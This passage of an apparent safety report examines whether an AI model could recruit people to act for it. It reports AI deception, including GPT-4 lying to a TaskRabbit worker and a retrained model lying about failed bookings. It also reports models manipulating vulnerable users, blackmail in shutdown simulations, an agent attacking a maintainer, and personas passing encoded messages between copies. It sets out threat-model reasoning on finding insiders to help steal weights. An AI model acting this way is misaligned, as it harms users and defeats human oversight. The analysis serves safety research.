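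The researchers also found signs that the potential had become real. Users had apparently adopted or acted on distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations, and had taken actions at odds with their own values in 0.018%. Some of the people with distorted beliefs ended relationships, filed documents, moved home or confronted supposed conspirators, and most of them kept believing. People who had sent Claude's drafts to partners, former partners or relatives often regretted it. The true rates are probably higher, because people who regret following the model's advice may never return to say so.

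So a small number of people do take serious steps in their own lives after a model agrees with them, though these steps are still far from sabotage. Anthropic also points out that the users asked for these answers, usually more than once, and that Claude went along with them rather than steering them. The study is therefore better evidence of how far some people will act on a model's answers than of what a model could persuade them to do on its behalf.

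The measure closest to obedience is what Sharma and colleagues call authority projection. Its severe form includes users who address Claude as "Master" and ask its permission for ordinary decisions. The classifier found severe cases in about 1 in 3,900 conversations, but it mistakenly included users who wanted Claude to call *them* "Master", so the rate of real submission is lower.

Conversations about relationships and lifestyle had some disempowerment potential about 8% of the time, compared with less than 1% for software development. The low rate for software shows that programmers seldom ask Claude to make personal decisions for them, but it is very little evidence of whether they would run commands Claude gave them. The screening step removed purely technical exchanges, and the rating scheme treats help with technical tasks as harmless, so a false message about a failed backup would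 probably not have counted as distortion.

### A model that learned whom to manipulate

In a separate sample of user-rated conversations, Sharma and colleagues found that conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received more thumbs-up ratings than average. Even users who seemed to have acted on false beliefs rated the conversations well. A developer who trained a model on such ratings could reward it for misleading susceptible users.

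Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They retrained Llama 3 8B, a small model with ordinary safety training, over several rounds on the users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In one setting the model acted as a therapist for people tempted by drugs, theft or violence. Most of the simulated users rewarded sound advice, but some, whom the researchers described as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, rewarded encouragement to give in.

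Even when only 2% of users belonged to this group, the model learned to encourage them while giving everybody else appropriate advice. Nobody told the model to look for vulnerable people, but it got the highest ratings by treating the two groups differently, so training pushed it to pick up cues that distinguished them. The effect persisted when the researchers stopped describing the vulnerable users as gullible but left other differences between the groups.

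Standard tests of sycophancy and toxic language missed the change. With 2% of users vulnerable, the retrained model scored the same as the original. Making safety data up to three quarters of the training set did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved the test scores. Using another model to filter out bad conversations before training worked better, but it could also backfire. In a booking task, the model trained without filtering learned to tell users that a failed booking had gone through. With filtering, it instead learned to talk users out of booking, which is harder to spot.

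That booking lie is uncomfortably similar to the story about the backup. The lie depended on the user being unable to see what the software had done, and careful people can't see that any more than gullible people can.

The therapy result is limited evidence because the users were language models, the chatbot was given text that described their weaknesses, and each exchange consisted of a single reply. The chatbot also encouraged users to do what they already wanted, and it gained only a rating. Finding a virologist and persuading her to do something she would normally refuse is much harder. But the chatbot was an eight-billion-parameter model from 2024 that would do badly on any serious hacking test, and it still learned to single out the susceptible 2% of its users without needing a plan. A developer who measures only the average effect on a cross-section of the public could easily miss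 a model like this.

### Are susceptible people ever well placed?

Well-placed people are less likely to be susceptible, perhaps much less. Organisations check the people they put in charge of dangerous things, and someone whose judgement is badly impaired will often struggle to keep a demanding job.

But a check at hiring covers only the past. Dolan (2026), in *"AI psychosis" appears rare but real*, reports that 61% of the cases at one large medical centre involved people in their first episode of psychosis, who may have had no history to find. And most causes of susceptibility aren't illnesses. Someone with a clean record can be exhausted, in debt, angry with an employer or convinced that the model deserves better treatment. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) collected 185 reports of harm, including 102 cases with delusions. The most common theme, found in 46% of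 those 102 cases, was that the AI was conscious. People can also believe this without being delusional, and some of them may work at AI companies, where they spend more time with models than almost anyone else. So the people best placed to help steal a model's weights might even be more susceptible than others.

Relatives, friends and colleagues often notice that something is wrong. Of those 185 reports, 90 came from somebody other than the user, mostly close relatives and partners. But a survey of this kind can't show how many cases nobody noticed, and people at home may not know what someone is doing on a server at work. Some heavy users also have few people around them. Sharma and colleagues estimate that the user's other support had collapsed in about a quarter of conversations where the user was moderately or severely dependent on Claude.

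OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* describes an optional feature that lets a user name a friend or relative whom the company may notify if there is a serious concern about self-harm. The feature wouldn't respond to an engineer copying a folder. Friends are generally a better defence against a month of manipulation than against one message, because they need time to notice a change.

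### When two people have to agree

Institutions rarely let one person do something catastrophic alone, and this is a stronger objection. Divide the 12,000 well-placed users into 6,000 pairs, and require both members of a pair to agree. If each has a 0.07% chance of being susceptible, independently of the other, the expected number of pairs in which both are susceptible is

$$6{,}000 \times 0.0007^2 \approx 0.003$$

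compared with 8.4 susceptible individuals without the rule. Few other measures would reduce the risk by a factor of nearly 3,000.

The figure of 0.003 assumes that the two people decide independently. If the second person trusts a colleague's request and approves it one time in ten, the expected number of pairs that go ahead is about 0.84. That is still a tenfold improvement, but it is far above 0.003. The two people might also ask the same assistant the same question, in which case the second person's agreement adds little as a check.

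A developer's own approval process belongs in a control argument, but an inability argument can fairly count a rule that exists wherever the harm could happen, because the model would have to act in a world with that rule. For example, every laboratory that holds a certain virus might require two people to open the freezer. The developer would have to show that the laboratories actually follow the rule.

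### Finding one person without alerting the rest

To recruit a particular kind of collaborator, a model would also have to recognise them. OpenAI points out, in discussing its own detection system, that when a condition is rare, even a very accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones. A manipulative model would have the same problem. Suppose it recognised all eight of the right people and wrongly picked only one in a thousand of the others. Among 1.2 billion users, it would approach 1.2 million wrong people. If it asked them for anything plainly sinister, some would post the conversation online within the hour, and one exposed attempt would cast suspicion on every copy of the model.

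This is probably the best reason to doubt that a public chatbot could recruit a willing saboteur. The model could reduce the number of reports by starting with harmless questions and dropping the subject when someone seemed wary, but it would have to judge people's reactions correctly an enormous number of times.

This protection is much weaker when the model can tell what somebody's job is. A coding assistant can often see which systems its user is working on, and an agent with access to email can see much more. If the model could reliably limit itself to the 12,000 well-placed users, it would pick about 12 wrong people along with the eight right ones at the same error rate. If its request looks like routine maintenance, the 12 who say no may assume that the assistant made a mistake.

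## What have AI systems already got people to do for them?

People have campaigned for AI systems, given them money, done small tasks for them and, in at least one case, broken an employer's rules on a system's behalf. None of this required technical skill from the systems. In most cases there is no evidence that the system had a plan, people did much of the work that headlines credited to the AI, and nothing came near a catastrophe. But some of these people spent their own money or free time, or risked their jobs, which is more than anyone had to do in the experiments.

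### Advocacy

In June 2022 Google suspended Blake Lemoine, an engineer who had become convinced that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient. In a conversation he transcribed, LaMDA called itself a person, discussed its rights and expressed a fear of being turned off. Lemoine had introduced the idea of sentience by telling the model he assumed it would like more people at Google to know it was sentient, and asking whether that was true. Language models tend to go along with such premises.

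Lemoine then published the transcripts and, according to *LaMDA Comes Alive?*, spoke to a member of the House Judiciary Committee about how Google was treating the model. He also found LaMDA a lawyer. Lodewick (2022), in *Google’s suspended AI engineer corrects the record*, reports Lemoine saying that LaMDA had asked for one and that he had only invited the man to his house, where LaMDA "chose to retain his services". Lemoine said the lawyer later backed off for fear of being disbarred. Nobody else has confirmed that LaMDA asked for a lawyer. Google said it had found Lemoine's claims baseless and had suspended him for leaking confidential information and for a series of provocative actions. It dismissed him that July. Kahn (2022), in *A.I. experts say the Google researcher’s claim that his chatbot became ‘sentient’*, found AI researchers about as close to agreement against him as they get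 on any question.

LaMDA could only write text and was far weaker than the models on sale today, yet a Google engineer risked and lost his job on its behalf. He acted openly, seeking publicity and legal help, as people often do for someone they think is being mistreated. Nobody has reported that he tried to copy the model or weaken a safeguard, but another engineer with the same belief and less faith in publicity might have done so.

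GPT-4o had a much larger following. On 7 August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users, who began protesting within hours. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 posts from 381 accounts over nine days. About 27% of the posts showed attachment to the model as a companion, and about 13% showed dependence on it for work. One student told Sam Altman that the new model was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". Within days OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying users. OpenAI (2026) later said that some subscribers had needed more time to move their work and had preferred GPT-4o's conversational style and warmth.

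In the same announcement, on 29 January 2026, OpenAI said it would retire the model from ChatGPT on 13 February because only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Campaigners objected that free users couldn't choose it and that ChatGPT kept switching everyone else to newer models, but this time OpenAI did not give way. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) collected 61,846 original posts with the campaign's hashtag from August 2025 to the end of March 2026. By October, according to the Chinese news report *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (量子位, 2026), the campaign was still going, its main petition had 23,930 signatures, and more than thirty people had held a vigil outside OpenAI's offices with hundreds of paper cranes.

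Users started and ran this campaign. There is no evidence that GPT-4o asked for it, and the model had no means of organising one. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) describes a researcher's concern that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement, which makes their attachment a safety problem in itself. That seems right, and it doesn't depend on the model wanting anything. A developer that finds a serious fault in a popular model may have to withdraw it against the wishes of paying customers, and in August 2025 such customers got a decision reversed in less than a week. They failed in February, probably because too few of them were left to matter commercially.

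The campaign's demands also changed. In February a second petition, which drew only 472 signatures, asked OpenAI to release GPT-4o's weights for non-commercial research. In July a coalition led by an Austrian digital rights organisation asked OpenAI to release them under an open licence, or at least promise not to delete them. Releasing the weights publicly would permanently put the model beyond its developer's control, which would also be the goal of a model trying to escape. These campaigners wanted the weights released because they were fond of the model or thought it worth preserving.

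Anthropic has made a small concession directly to a model. Before retiring Claude Opus 3 in January 2026, the company interviewed it about its development and its wishes for later models. The model answered that it would like to go on writing down its thoughts, and 量子位 reports that Anthropic gave it a blog a few weeks later. Anthropic had invited the request and could grant it easily, but it still acted because of the model's stated wish.

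Some people have spread messages on a chatbot's behalf. Adele Lopez read through hundreds, possibly thousands, of Reddit accounts by hand and describes the pattern in *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025). Lopez calls the characters that the chatbots adopted "spiral personas" because they keep returning to spirals, recursion and their own awakening. Most began with GPT-4o. From April 2025, users reported that their AI had woken up. About a month later, many were posting long manifestos for it, and by the summer some were letting it write almost all of their comments.

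They also worked on projects:

- Some spread "seeds", which are prompts meant to bring out a similar persona in somebody else's chatbot. Lopez tried a few and about half of them worked.
- Some shared "spores", files that describe one persona fully enough to recreate it, including on another company's model.
- Others built forums and websites, or campaigned for AI rights.
- A few passed messages between two personas. In one case the messages were in base64, an encoding that people can't read without converting it first.

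These users carried text by hand between copies of a chatbot in separate accounts, which let the copies communicate and leave notes for their successors. Many of the manifestos were openly intended to end up in the training data of later models. The content was mostly harmless mysticism, and Lopez thought the few plans for replacing civilisation were "very silly". But the personas needed no technical skill to get a channel between copies, because people were willing to copy and paste.

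It's much less clear that anyone, human or AI, planned this. Lopez thinks the personas most likely arose mainly by accident, because texts that prompt people to repost them spread further than other texts. Often the user wanted an awakening and began with a seed found online. One commenter objected to the comparison with parasites, arguing that a person who believes a sentient being is in trouble will naturally try to help it, and may simply be wrong about the facts. Lopez agreed that altruism and curiosity played a part but thought the AI had also inflated users' sense of their own importance.

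Someone who helps a model out of misplaced kindness is still a human collaborator, so the objection makes the users more sympathetic but no less useful to the model. The evidence is a bigger weakness. One person read public posts, without a count of the users involved or a comparison group, and the users mainly wrote and posted things. Lopez also saw the phenomenon decline noticeably after OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o that August.

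### Money

Truth Terminal is a bot that posts jokes and musings on X. Andy Ayrey, whom Helm describes as an artist and web designer in rural New Zealand, made it by training an open model, Llama 70B, on conversations with a modified version of Claude. In the summer of 2024, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen began chatting with it. According to DL News, the bot posted that it could use money for things including a "CPU to call my own" and a gift for its creator. In July, Andreessen sent $50,000 in bitcoin.

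That October an anonymous developer created a joke cryptocurrency called GOAT, inspired by the bot's posts, and the bot endorsed it. Horowitz and Andreessen (2024), in *Truth Terminal*, put the coin's value later that month at $300 million. The story soon became that an AI had launched its own currency and manipulated people into making it rich.

Most of that version is wrong. Protos' *Marc Andreessen gave an AI agent $50,000 of bitcoin* (2024) explains that neither Ayrey nor the bot created the coin. Andreessen knew that his money was going to a person, and he called it a research grant to the bot and its creator. The $300 million is the latest price multiplied by the number of coins, and the price would have collapsed if the holders had all tried to sell. Still, strangers did send coins to the bot's wallet, and CIP's *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons* puts the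 bot's holdings of GOAT at more than a million dollars.

It is unclear how much of the work Ayrey did. He created the bitcoin wallet. He told The Daily Dot that he never posted to the account himself and had deleted only two posts. But International Business Times' *Permissionless Funding* reports that he filtered the bot's replies before they went out, and he told CIP that he chose among branches of the text it produced. So the model wrote the jokes and a person picked from them. Ayrey also said the bot had persuaded him, through its "humor and stickiness", to take actions on its behalf. As the artist behind a successful project, he has reasons to say so, but the claim is plausible, and a model's own operator is an obvious first person for it to persuade.

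AI Village is a plainer test of fundraising. AI Digest runs it, giving several AI agents a computer each, a shared chat and a goal, and letting the public watch. In 2025 the goal was to raise as much money as possible for charity. Tekofsky's *Season 1 Recap* reports that the agents raised $1,481 for Helen Keller International and $503 for the Malaria Consortium over 30 days, running for about two hours a day. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did most of the useful work. It set up the donation page, ran a Twitter account, sent out a press release and answered questions from the public. It also wrote a thank-you email to donors but sent it to an address it had made up, and a human pointed out that the address did not exist.

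In 2026 AI Digest repeated the exercise with much stronger models, this time for Doctors Without Borders. The models built several websites, a quiz and a promotional video, and raised $510. AI Digest's *#rest Collaboration Showcase* reports 17 donors, who gave an average of $30. *More capable AI, less money raised* (Tekofsky, 2026) attributes the lower total mainly to a smaller audience, since viewers had given most of the money in the first year. AI Digest had also closed the chat to humans, who had both helped and distracted the agents in 2025. The organisers also restricted the agents' unsolicited messages to people, according to *$320 Raised for MSF! An Update from the AI Village*, a post by one of the agents, Gemini 3.1 Pro (2026).

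The agents then spent much of their effort promoting the fundraiser to other AIs. On one small blogging site for agents, Claude Opus wrote 187,270 of the 187,460 comments. Too much changed between the two years for the comparison to be a good measure of persuasive ability, though the lack of an audience is similar to the midterms. In both years a human also chose the goal, and the agents asked openly for money for a good cause. Getting $30 from a stranger for Doctors Without Borders isn't much like getting $30,000 for an unexplained purpose.

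### Labour

The most famous case of an AI using a human worker comes from early 2023. Before releasing GPT-4, OpenAI let the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, test whether the model could acquire resources and copy itself. In one exercise, the model had to get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep out bots. It messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site where people hire others for odd jobs, for help. The worker asked, half joking, whether it was a robot. The researchers had told the model to write out its reasoning, and it wrote that it should not reveal it was a robot and should make up an excuse. It replied that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle.

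In this exercise, a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and carried out the model's instructions, because the model could not use a web browser. People often retell this inaccurately as an AI going out and hiring a human. The Alignment Research Center concluded that the version of GPT-4 it tested was ineffective at copying itself and gathering resources. The model did come up with the lie, which nobody had told it to tell. The favour was trivial and took a few minutes, but the exercise has the same structure as the backup example.

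AI Village's agents have also got people to turn up in person. After the 2025 fundraiser, the agents chose to write a story and share it with 100 people at a live event. AI Digest's *Interactive AI explainers* records that 23 people came to a park for it.

The clearest attempt by an AI agent to coerce someone happened in February 2026. An agent using the name MJ Rathbun submitted a change to matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts, and published a personal attack on the volunteer maintainer who rejected it. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes et al., 2026) describes this as an attempt to coerce him into reversing his decision. The rejection stood. An anonymous person who said they operated the agent later wrote that they had neither told it to attack him nor read the post before it appeared. If that is true, this is a rare real case in which an agent chose to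 pressure a particular person to achieve its goal. The attempt was clumsy, and after the maintainer wrote about it publicly, the agent had far more critics than before.

Blackmail by AI has so far happened only in simulations. In tests that Anthropic published in 2025, models from several companies learned that a fictional executive was having an affair and was about to shut them down. Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose the affair in 96% of runs. Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on those tests. In Lynch and colleagues' newer simulations, models coached a simulated person to disclose confidential information, which is closer to how a real model might use a well-placed person.

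### Violence and self-harm

On Christmas Day 2021, police arrested Jaswant Singh Chail, 19, in the grounds of Windsor Castle, which he had entered armed and intending to kill the Queen. In the preceding weeks he had exchanged more than 5,000 messages with a chatbot companion he had created on the Replika app. When he told it he was an assassin, it replied that it was impressed, and it encouraged him when he described his plan.

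The plan was Chail's own. He wanted revenge for a 1919 massacre by British troops in India, and he had already applied for jobs that might have brought him near the royal family. In October 2023 a judge sentenced him to nine years and found that his thoughts of killing had begun before his psychosis. The AI companion's replies expressed agreement with a purpose he already had, and nobody has suggested that the companion had a purpose of its own.

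Later cases concern ChatGPT. In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former marketing executive in Connecticut, killed his mother and himself. He believed she was spying on him, and ChatGPT had apparently told him his fears were justified and suggested that he test her. The same month, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicidal thoughts and talked him out of telling his parents. That case is still before the court. Seven more lawsuits followed in November, alleging that GPT-4o had manipulated users' emotions over long conversations.

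The models gained nothing from any of these deaths, and there is no evidence that they were pursuing anything. It's hard to know what would have happened without the models, since several of these people were already very unwell. The Chail case is probably the most instructive for an inability argument. His chatbot could barely hold a conversation by today's standards, but it didn't need to create a violent intention because he already had one. Likewise, a misaligned model looking for help with something terrible might do better to find a person who already wants it and agree with them than to persuade a decent person.

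### Loyalty without direction

An AI system with devoted users can't necessarily direct them. Nearly everyone in these cases did something that fitted what they already believed or enjoyed. GPT-4o's admirers wanted GPT-4o back, and donors to AI Village were glad to help a charity. Nobody knows how many of those admirers would have copied a file or lied to an employer for the model, because they never faced such a request.

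A model that did ask people to do things might get much more than these systems got by accident, or it might get less, because a request can make people stop trusting it. In Lopez's account, people who lost faith in their spiral personas usually did so because of a lie that was too blatant.

Documented cases are also mostly public ones, because campaigners and donors want other people to know what they are doing, and lawsuits leave records. An engineer who did something for a model and thought it was routine maintenance would not know there was anything to report.

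## How much harm have people done by persuasion alone?

No AI system is known to have tried, for its own purposes, to talk people into serious harm. People have done this to one another many times, some starting with little money and no official position. These cases give a rough idea of how far persuasion can go without technical skill, though very few of them involved words alone.

### A voice on the telephone

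The closest human parallel to a chatbot is probably a man who directed people by phone without ever meeting them. From 1994 to 2004 he called restaurants and shops across the United States, usually claiming to be a police officer, and told the manager that an employee had stolen something. He then persuaded the manager to detain and strip-search the employee. Reports of more than 70 such calls came from 30 states. *McDonald's Corporation v. Louise Ogborn, Donna J. Summers, and Kim Dockery* (Acree, 2009), a Kentucky appeal ruling, reports more than thirty successes at McDonald's restaurants alone.

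The worst known call reached a McDonald's in Mount Washington, Kentucky, on 9 April 2004. It came from a pay phone in Florida, more than 600 miles away, according to WHAS11's *The highly publicized strip-search hoax that stunned a Kentucky community*. The caller described a suspect, and the assistant manager thought the description matched an 18-year-old who had just finished her shift. The caller told the young woman she could be searched in the office or be arrested and searched at the police station. After she agreed to the office search, he had the manager take away her clothes and phone.

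The caller then asked for a man to sit with the employee. The manager brought in a cook, who spoke to the caller for several minutes, told the manager that the situation was unacceptable and went back to work. The caller then asked the manager whether she was married, and got her to bring in her fiancé, who did not work there. On the caller's instructions, the fiancé sexually assaulted the employee. The call ended after more than three hours, when a maintenance man and several other employees decided it was a fraud.

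The fiancé went to prison. The police suspected a Florida security guard of being the caller and said the hoaxes stopped after his arrest, but a jury acquitted him.

The caller used a phone card and a false identity, and relied on people in the building for the office, the authority over a teenage employee and the physical force. None of those people had to change their opinions, unlike participants in the persuasion experiments. Acree notes that the experts in the case all attributed the events to a strong instinct to obey perceived authority. The cook's refusal didn't protect the victim, because the caller asked for somebody else.

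The first exposed hoax did not put everyone on guard. Associated Press' *Hoax involving strip-search calls crosses country* reports that embarrassed restaurant companies were often reluctant to publicise the cases, and that police forces took years to connect them. McDonald's lawyers had documented the calls, and Acree found good evidence that the company's management had deliberately not warned its restaurants. This weakens the idea that a manipulative chatbot would be discovered at its first failed attempt. An AI company may hold all the conversations in one place, which gives it an advantage over police forces spread across thirty states, but somebody still has to report the problem or look for it.

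### Orders from another room

Stanley Milgram, a psychologist at Yale, measured how much less people obey an authority who is absent. In 1961 and 1962 he told volunteers they were helping with a study of memory. An experimenter instructed them to give a man an electric shock each time he answered a question wrongly, raising the voltage with each shock, up to 450 volts. The man was an actor and the shocks were fake. Psychiatrists had predicted that about one volunteer in a thousand would continue to 450 volts.

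In Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014), in *Meta-Milgram*, three psychologists went back to the original records and compared 21 versions of the experiment. These are some of the results:

| Version | Went to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Standard, with the experimenter in the room | 25 of 40 |
| Experimenter leaves and can be reached by telephone | 9 of 40 |
| Experimenter leaves recorded instructions | 15 of 40 |
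| Two other "volunteers" (actors) refuse to go on | 4 of 40 |
| Somebody else presses the switch | 37 of 40 |
| Volunteer chooses the voltage | 1 of 40 |
| The victim is a friend or relative | 3 of 20 |

Haslam and colleagues found that, across all versions of Milgram's experiment, volunteers obeyed less when the experimenter was farther away, even after allowing for the other differences. Milgram writes in *The Perils of Obedience* that the experimenter could often get a disobedient volunteer to continue by returning to the room.

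This is good evidence that a text model would have less authority than a person standing over somebody. But 9 out of 40 is still 22.5%, and someone giving orders remotely can try several people. If each has a 22.5% chance of obeying, and they decide independently, the chance that at least one of ten obeys is

$$1 - (1 - 0.225)^{10} \approx 0.92$$

Nearly everyone carried on when someone else worked the switch and they only had to read out the words, so a model might get further by dividing a harmful task among several people than by asking one person to do all of it. But two colleagues who refused were enough to stop nine volunteers in ten, so a model would do better to approach people separately.

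None of these percentages should be used in a safety case without adjustment. Many volunteers seem to have doubted that the shocks were real, and recordings show that the experimenter often departed from his script to press volunteers to continue. Both would make people look more willing to hurt a stranger than they were. But the percentages may also understate how readily people follow instructions at work. Milgram points out that the experimenter couldn't punish anyone for refusing or reward anyone for continuing, whereas an employer usually can.

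### Manson and Jones

Charles Manson had spent more than half his life in institutions before he gathered a commune of mostly young followers in California in the late 1960s. At its peak it had about 100 members, who often took drugs. In the summer of 1969 some of them murdered nine people. On the best-known night, Manson stayed behind while followers went to a house in Los Angeles and killed five people, including the actress Sharon Tate, who was eight and a half months pregnant.

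Manson is an obvious example of someone who got others to kill for him by force of personality, since he had little money and no office. But he also used violence, and had shot a man a few weeks before the murders. His followers saw him every day, and most had little contact with anyone who might have talked them out of it.

Jim Jones had far more resources. He founded a church in Indianapolis in 1955, moved it to California and built it up to between 3,000 and 5,000 members. For a time he chaired San Francisco's housing authority. In the 1970s about a thousand of his followers moved to Jonestown, a settlement they had built in the jungle of Guyana. On 18 November 1978, gunmen from the settlement killed a visiting US congressman and four other people at a nearby airstrip, and Jones told the residents to take poison. In all, 918 people died that day, including Jones.

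Jim Jones used coercion as well as persuasion to bring about the deaths at Jonestown, which are often called a mass suicide. About a third of the dead were children, armed guards stood by, and some residents had earlier written to Jones begging him to let them go home. By then he controlled their food, their news and whether they could leave. Christine Miller argued against him in front of the others that day, and as far as anyone knows she was the only one who did. Persuasion explains how most of the adults came to be there, but that took Jones more than twenty years.

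### Followers with scientific training

Shoko Asahara, a yoga teacher, founded the Japanese religious movement Aum Shinrikyo in the 1980s. His recruits included Kenichi Hirose, who had graduated top of his year in applied physics and published research on superconductors, and Ikuo Hayashi, an experienced heart doctor. Hideo Murai, who had studied astrophysics, ran the movement's ministry of science.

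Aum's members made the nerve agent sarin and killed eight people with it in the city of Matsumoto in 1994. On 20 March 1995, they released it on Tokyo subway trains, killing another 14 people and injuring at least a thousand. Hirose and Hayashi were among those who released it.

Asahara had no scientific training, so testing his own knowledge would have given no warning of any of this. His recruits also don't fit the stereotype of lonely or disturbed people who will believe anything. Hirose, a young physicist, had reasonably started to wonder whether his university studies could help society.

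Aum had scientists, money and several years to work, yet it killed far fewer people than died at Jonestown, so expert followers evidently don't guarantee a catastrophe. But Jones's victims were mostly people he had gathered around him, while the subway passengers Aum attacked had nothing to do with Asahara. His followers' skills let Asahara harm far more strangers than Manson's followers did with knives and guns.

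### Recruiting people on the inside

Intelligence services try to recruit well-placed people, and the traditional summary of why someone agrees is MICE, which stands for money, ideology, compromise (usually meaning blackmail) and ego. Charney (2014), in *The Psychology of Espionage*, traces it to the memoir of a former KGB major and treats it as common sense more than research. A text model can appeal to ideology and ego with words alone. It would need access to funds to offer money and to private information to blackmail someone, and some AI agents have both.

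Recruiters sometimes win over people with distinguished records. Japanese naval intelligence recruited Frederick Rutland, a Royal Navy officer who had fought bravely in the First World War, and he passed on information about American naval aviation (Doyle, 2025).

Of 140 Americans known to have spied or tried to, 87 volunteered, 24 joined through family or friends, and only 29 began because a foreign service approached them. John Walker, a US Navy communications specialist, walked into the Soviet embassy in Washington and offered to spy. He then drew in his brother, his son and a friend. Herbig (2017), in *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947*, recalls the outrage in 1985 when it emerged that Walker had been betraying the Navy for 20 years.

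These numbers cover only people the authorities identified, and a skilled recruiter's agents may be harder to catch than someone who turns up at an embassy. Still, like the case of Jaswant Singh Chail, they suggest that finding people who are already willing matters more than persuading loyal people to turn. A chatbot could be well placed to find them. An aggrieved employee has to take a frightening step to contact a foreign government, but may already complain to an assistant about work every evening.

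It's hard to isolate the effect of persuasion in these cases, because the services also had trained officers, cash and somewhere for the spy to flee to. But the cases do show that vetting and security clearance don't keep out everyone who might help an outsider.

### Hate radio in Rwanda

The best measurement of words leading to mass violence comes from the Rwandan genocide of 1994. Extremists from the Hutu majority organised the killing of between 500,000 and a million people, most of them from the Tutsi minority. The radio station RTLM called for the extermination of the Tutsi throughout the genocide.

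*Propaganda and Conflict* (Yanagizawa-Drott, 2014) estimates that the radio station RTLM's broadcasts led about 51,000 people to take part in the Rwandan genocide, or 10% of all perpetrators. Rwanda's hills block radio signals irregularly, so some villages could hear RTLM while otherwise similar ones could not. Yanagizawa-Drott compared how many people in each village the authorities later prosecuted for violence. Reception of another station, which did not incite genocide, had no such effect, so RTLM's content seems to have mattered, not just access to radio.

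Much of the effect was indirect. The broadcasts added about 6,000 militia members in villages that could hear them and another 16,000 through spillovers between neighbouring villages. This fits interviews with perpetrators, which suggest that the station won over a limited number of local leaders, who then recruited others face to face. Milgram's experimenter lost most of his influence when he left the room, but RTLM avoided this problem by having local people who could persuade others in person.

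The station also spoke for a government, and it told listeners that nobody would punish them for killing Tutsis or taking their property. The militias already existed. The political scientist Scott Straus argues that the station's messages mattered only within a wider context of violence. Good Authority's *Rhetoric and violence in the Rwandan genocide II* finds this plausible and points out that an estimate of the broadcasts' effect can't disprove it. The 10% estimate measures what propaganda added to a state campaign of murder, not what the same broadcasts would have done in a country at peace. It also counts participants rather than deaths.

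### How large the harm became

| Persuader | What others supplied | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hoax caller | Managers' authority over staff | Dozens of abusive searches, some with sexual assault |
| Manson | A shared household, weapons, the killing itself | 9 deaths |
| Asahara | Money, scientific and medical training | At least 22 deaths from sarin |
| Jones | Money, labour, armed guards | 918 deaths |
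| RTLM | A transmitter, a government, militias | About 51,000 more participants in a genocide |

So people who started with little more than an ability to win others over have caused deaths in the tens and hundreds. Only the case backed by state power had a far higher death toll. Adolf Hitler also started out as a speaker with few resources, but to cause deaths on a far larger scale he needed more than thirteen years, a party with its own paramilitary force and then the German state.

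The 918 deaths at Jonestown were 82 short of the 1,000 that Buhl and colleagues use as the threshold in their sketch of a safety case. A developer could truthfully say that no one on the list met that threshold by persuasion with few resources, but this is not very reassuring. The toll stopped at 918 because Jones had roughly that many people within reach, not because of any limit on persuasion itself.

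### The persuaders nobody remembers

All of these cases are famous because they succeeded. Most people who claim a special revelation attract hardly anyone, and most of the groups that do form never kill anybody. The share of such people who become dangerous must be tiny, but no one can calculate it because no one keeps a record of the ones who failed.

There is a little evidence of how often the telephone hoaxes worked. Deseret News' *Restaurant falls for strip search prank* (2003) describes how one Applebee's restaurant in Salt Lake County obeyed the caller while two others dismissed him. Investigators learned of those two only because they were looking into the one that obeyed, so a success rate of one in three is probably too high. At that rate, 70 successes would have taken about 210 calls. At one in a hundred, they would have taken 7,000, which is about two calls a day for ten years.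 One man with a phone card could have made either number of calls, so the 70 successes don't show whether he was extraordinarily persuasive or just persistent.

This selection effect defeats any argument that a model with ordinary human persuasiveness would *probably* cause another Jonestown, since ordinary people almost never cause anything like it. It gives much less support to the claim that a model *could not* do so, because a single case is enough to show that a persuader with the right abilities and circumstances can.

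Why the others failed also matters. If success depends mainly on luck, such as meeting the right person at the right time, a model that makes millions of attempts has a large advantage. If it depends on a rare talent, more attempts may not help, because every copy of the model is equally talented. The hoaxes seem to have depended more on luck, and Jonestown more on talent.

### Presence against numbers

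A text model lacks most of what Manson, Jones and Asahara relied on. It can't live with its followers, move them to a jungle or post guards to keep them there. Living together added a lot to the leader's influence in all three groups, because it surrounded members with other believers and cut them off from people who would have objected. A model also has no legal identity, so it would need a person or a company to rent a building or hold property for it. And users can end a conversation by closing the chat window, whereas Jones's followers could not easily leave.

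But an AI model can hold millions of conversations at once, at any hour, without getting tired or needing any one of them to succeed. Jones had to build his congregation from nothing, whereas a popular chatbot already has users who return every day and tell it about their jobs, debts and quarrels. The hoax caller had to ask the manager whether she was married, but an assistant with access to her email would already have had that information.

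Of all these people, the caller had the fewest advantages over a model. He was not part of his victims' lives, and his only hold over them was what they believed. He had a human voice, but several chatbots now have one too, and fraudsters already use AI to create false identities. He relied mainly on claiming police authority, which worked only until somebody checked. Acree found that proper training or a warning would have stopped the hoaxes from succeeding again, and a deputy quoted in Deseret News advised calling the police department back. That advice is harder to apply to a workplace AI assistant, because an engineer who doubts its instruction and checks will find that it really is the assistant her employer installed.

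## Is influence over people already covered by tests of other capabilities?

The hoax caller relied on other people's authority, and Asahara relied on his scientists' training. A developer could accept that such things happen and still argue that a safety case needs no separate evidence about persuasion, because tests of technical capability already cover it. This is the reduction argument, which treats influence over people as reducible to other abilities.

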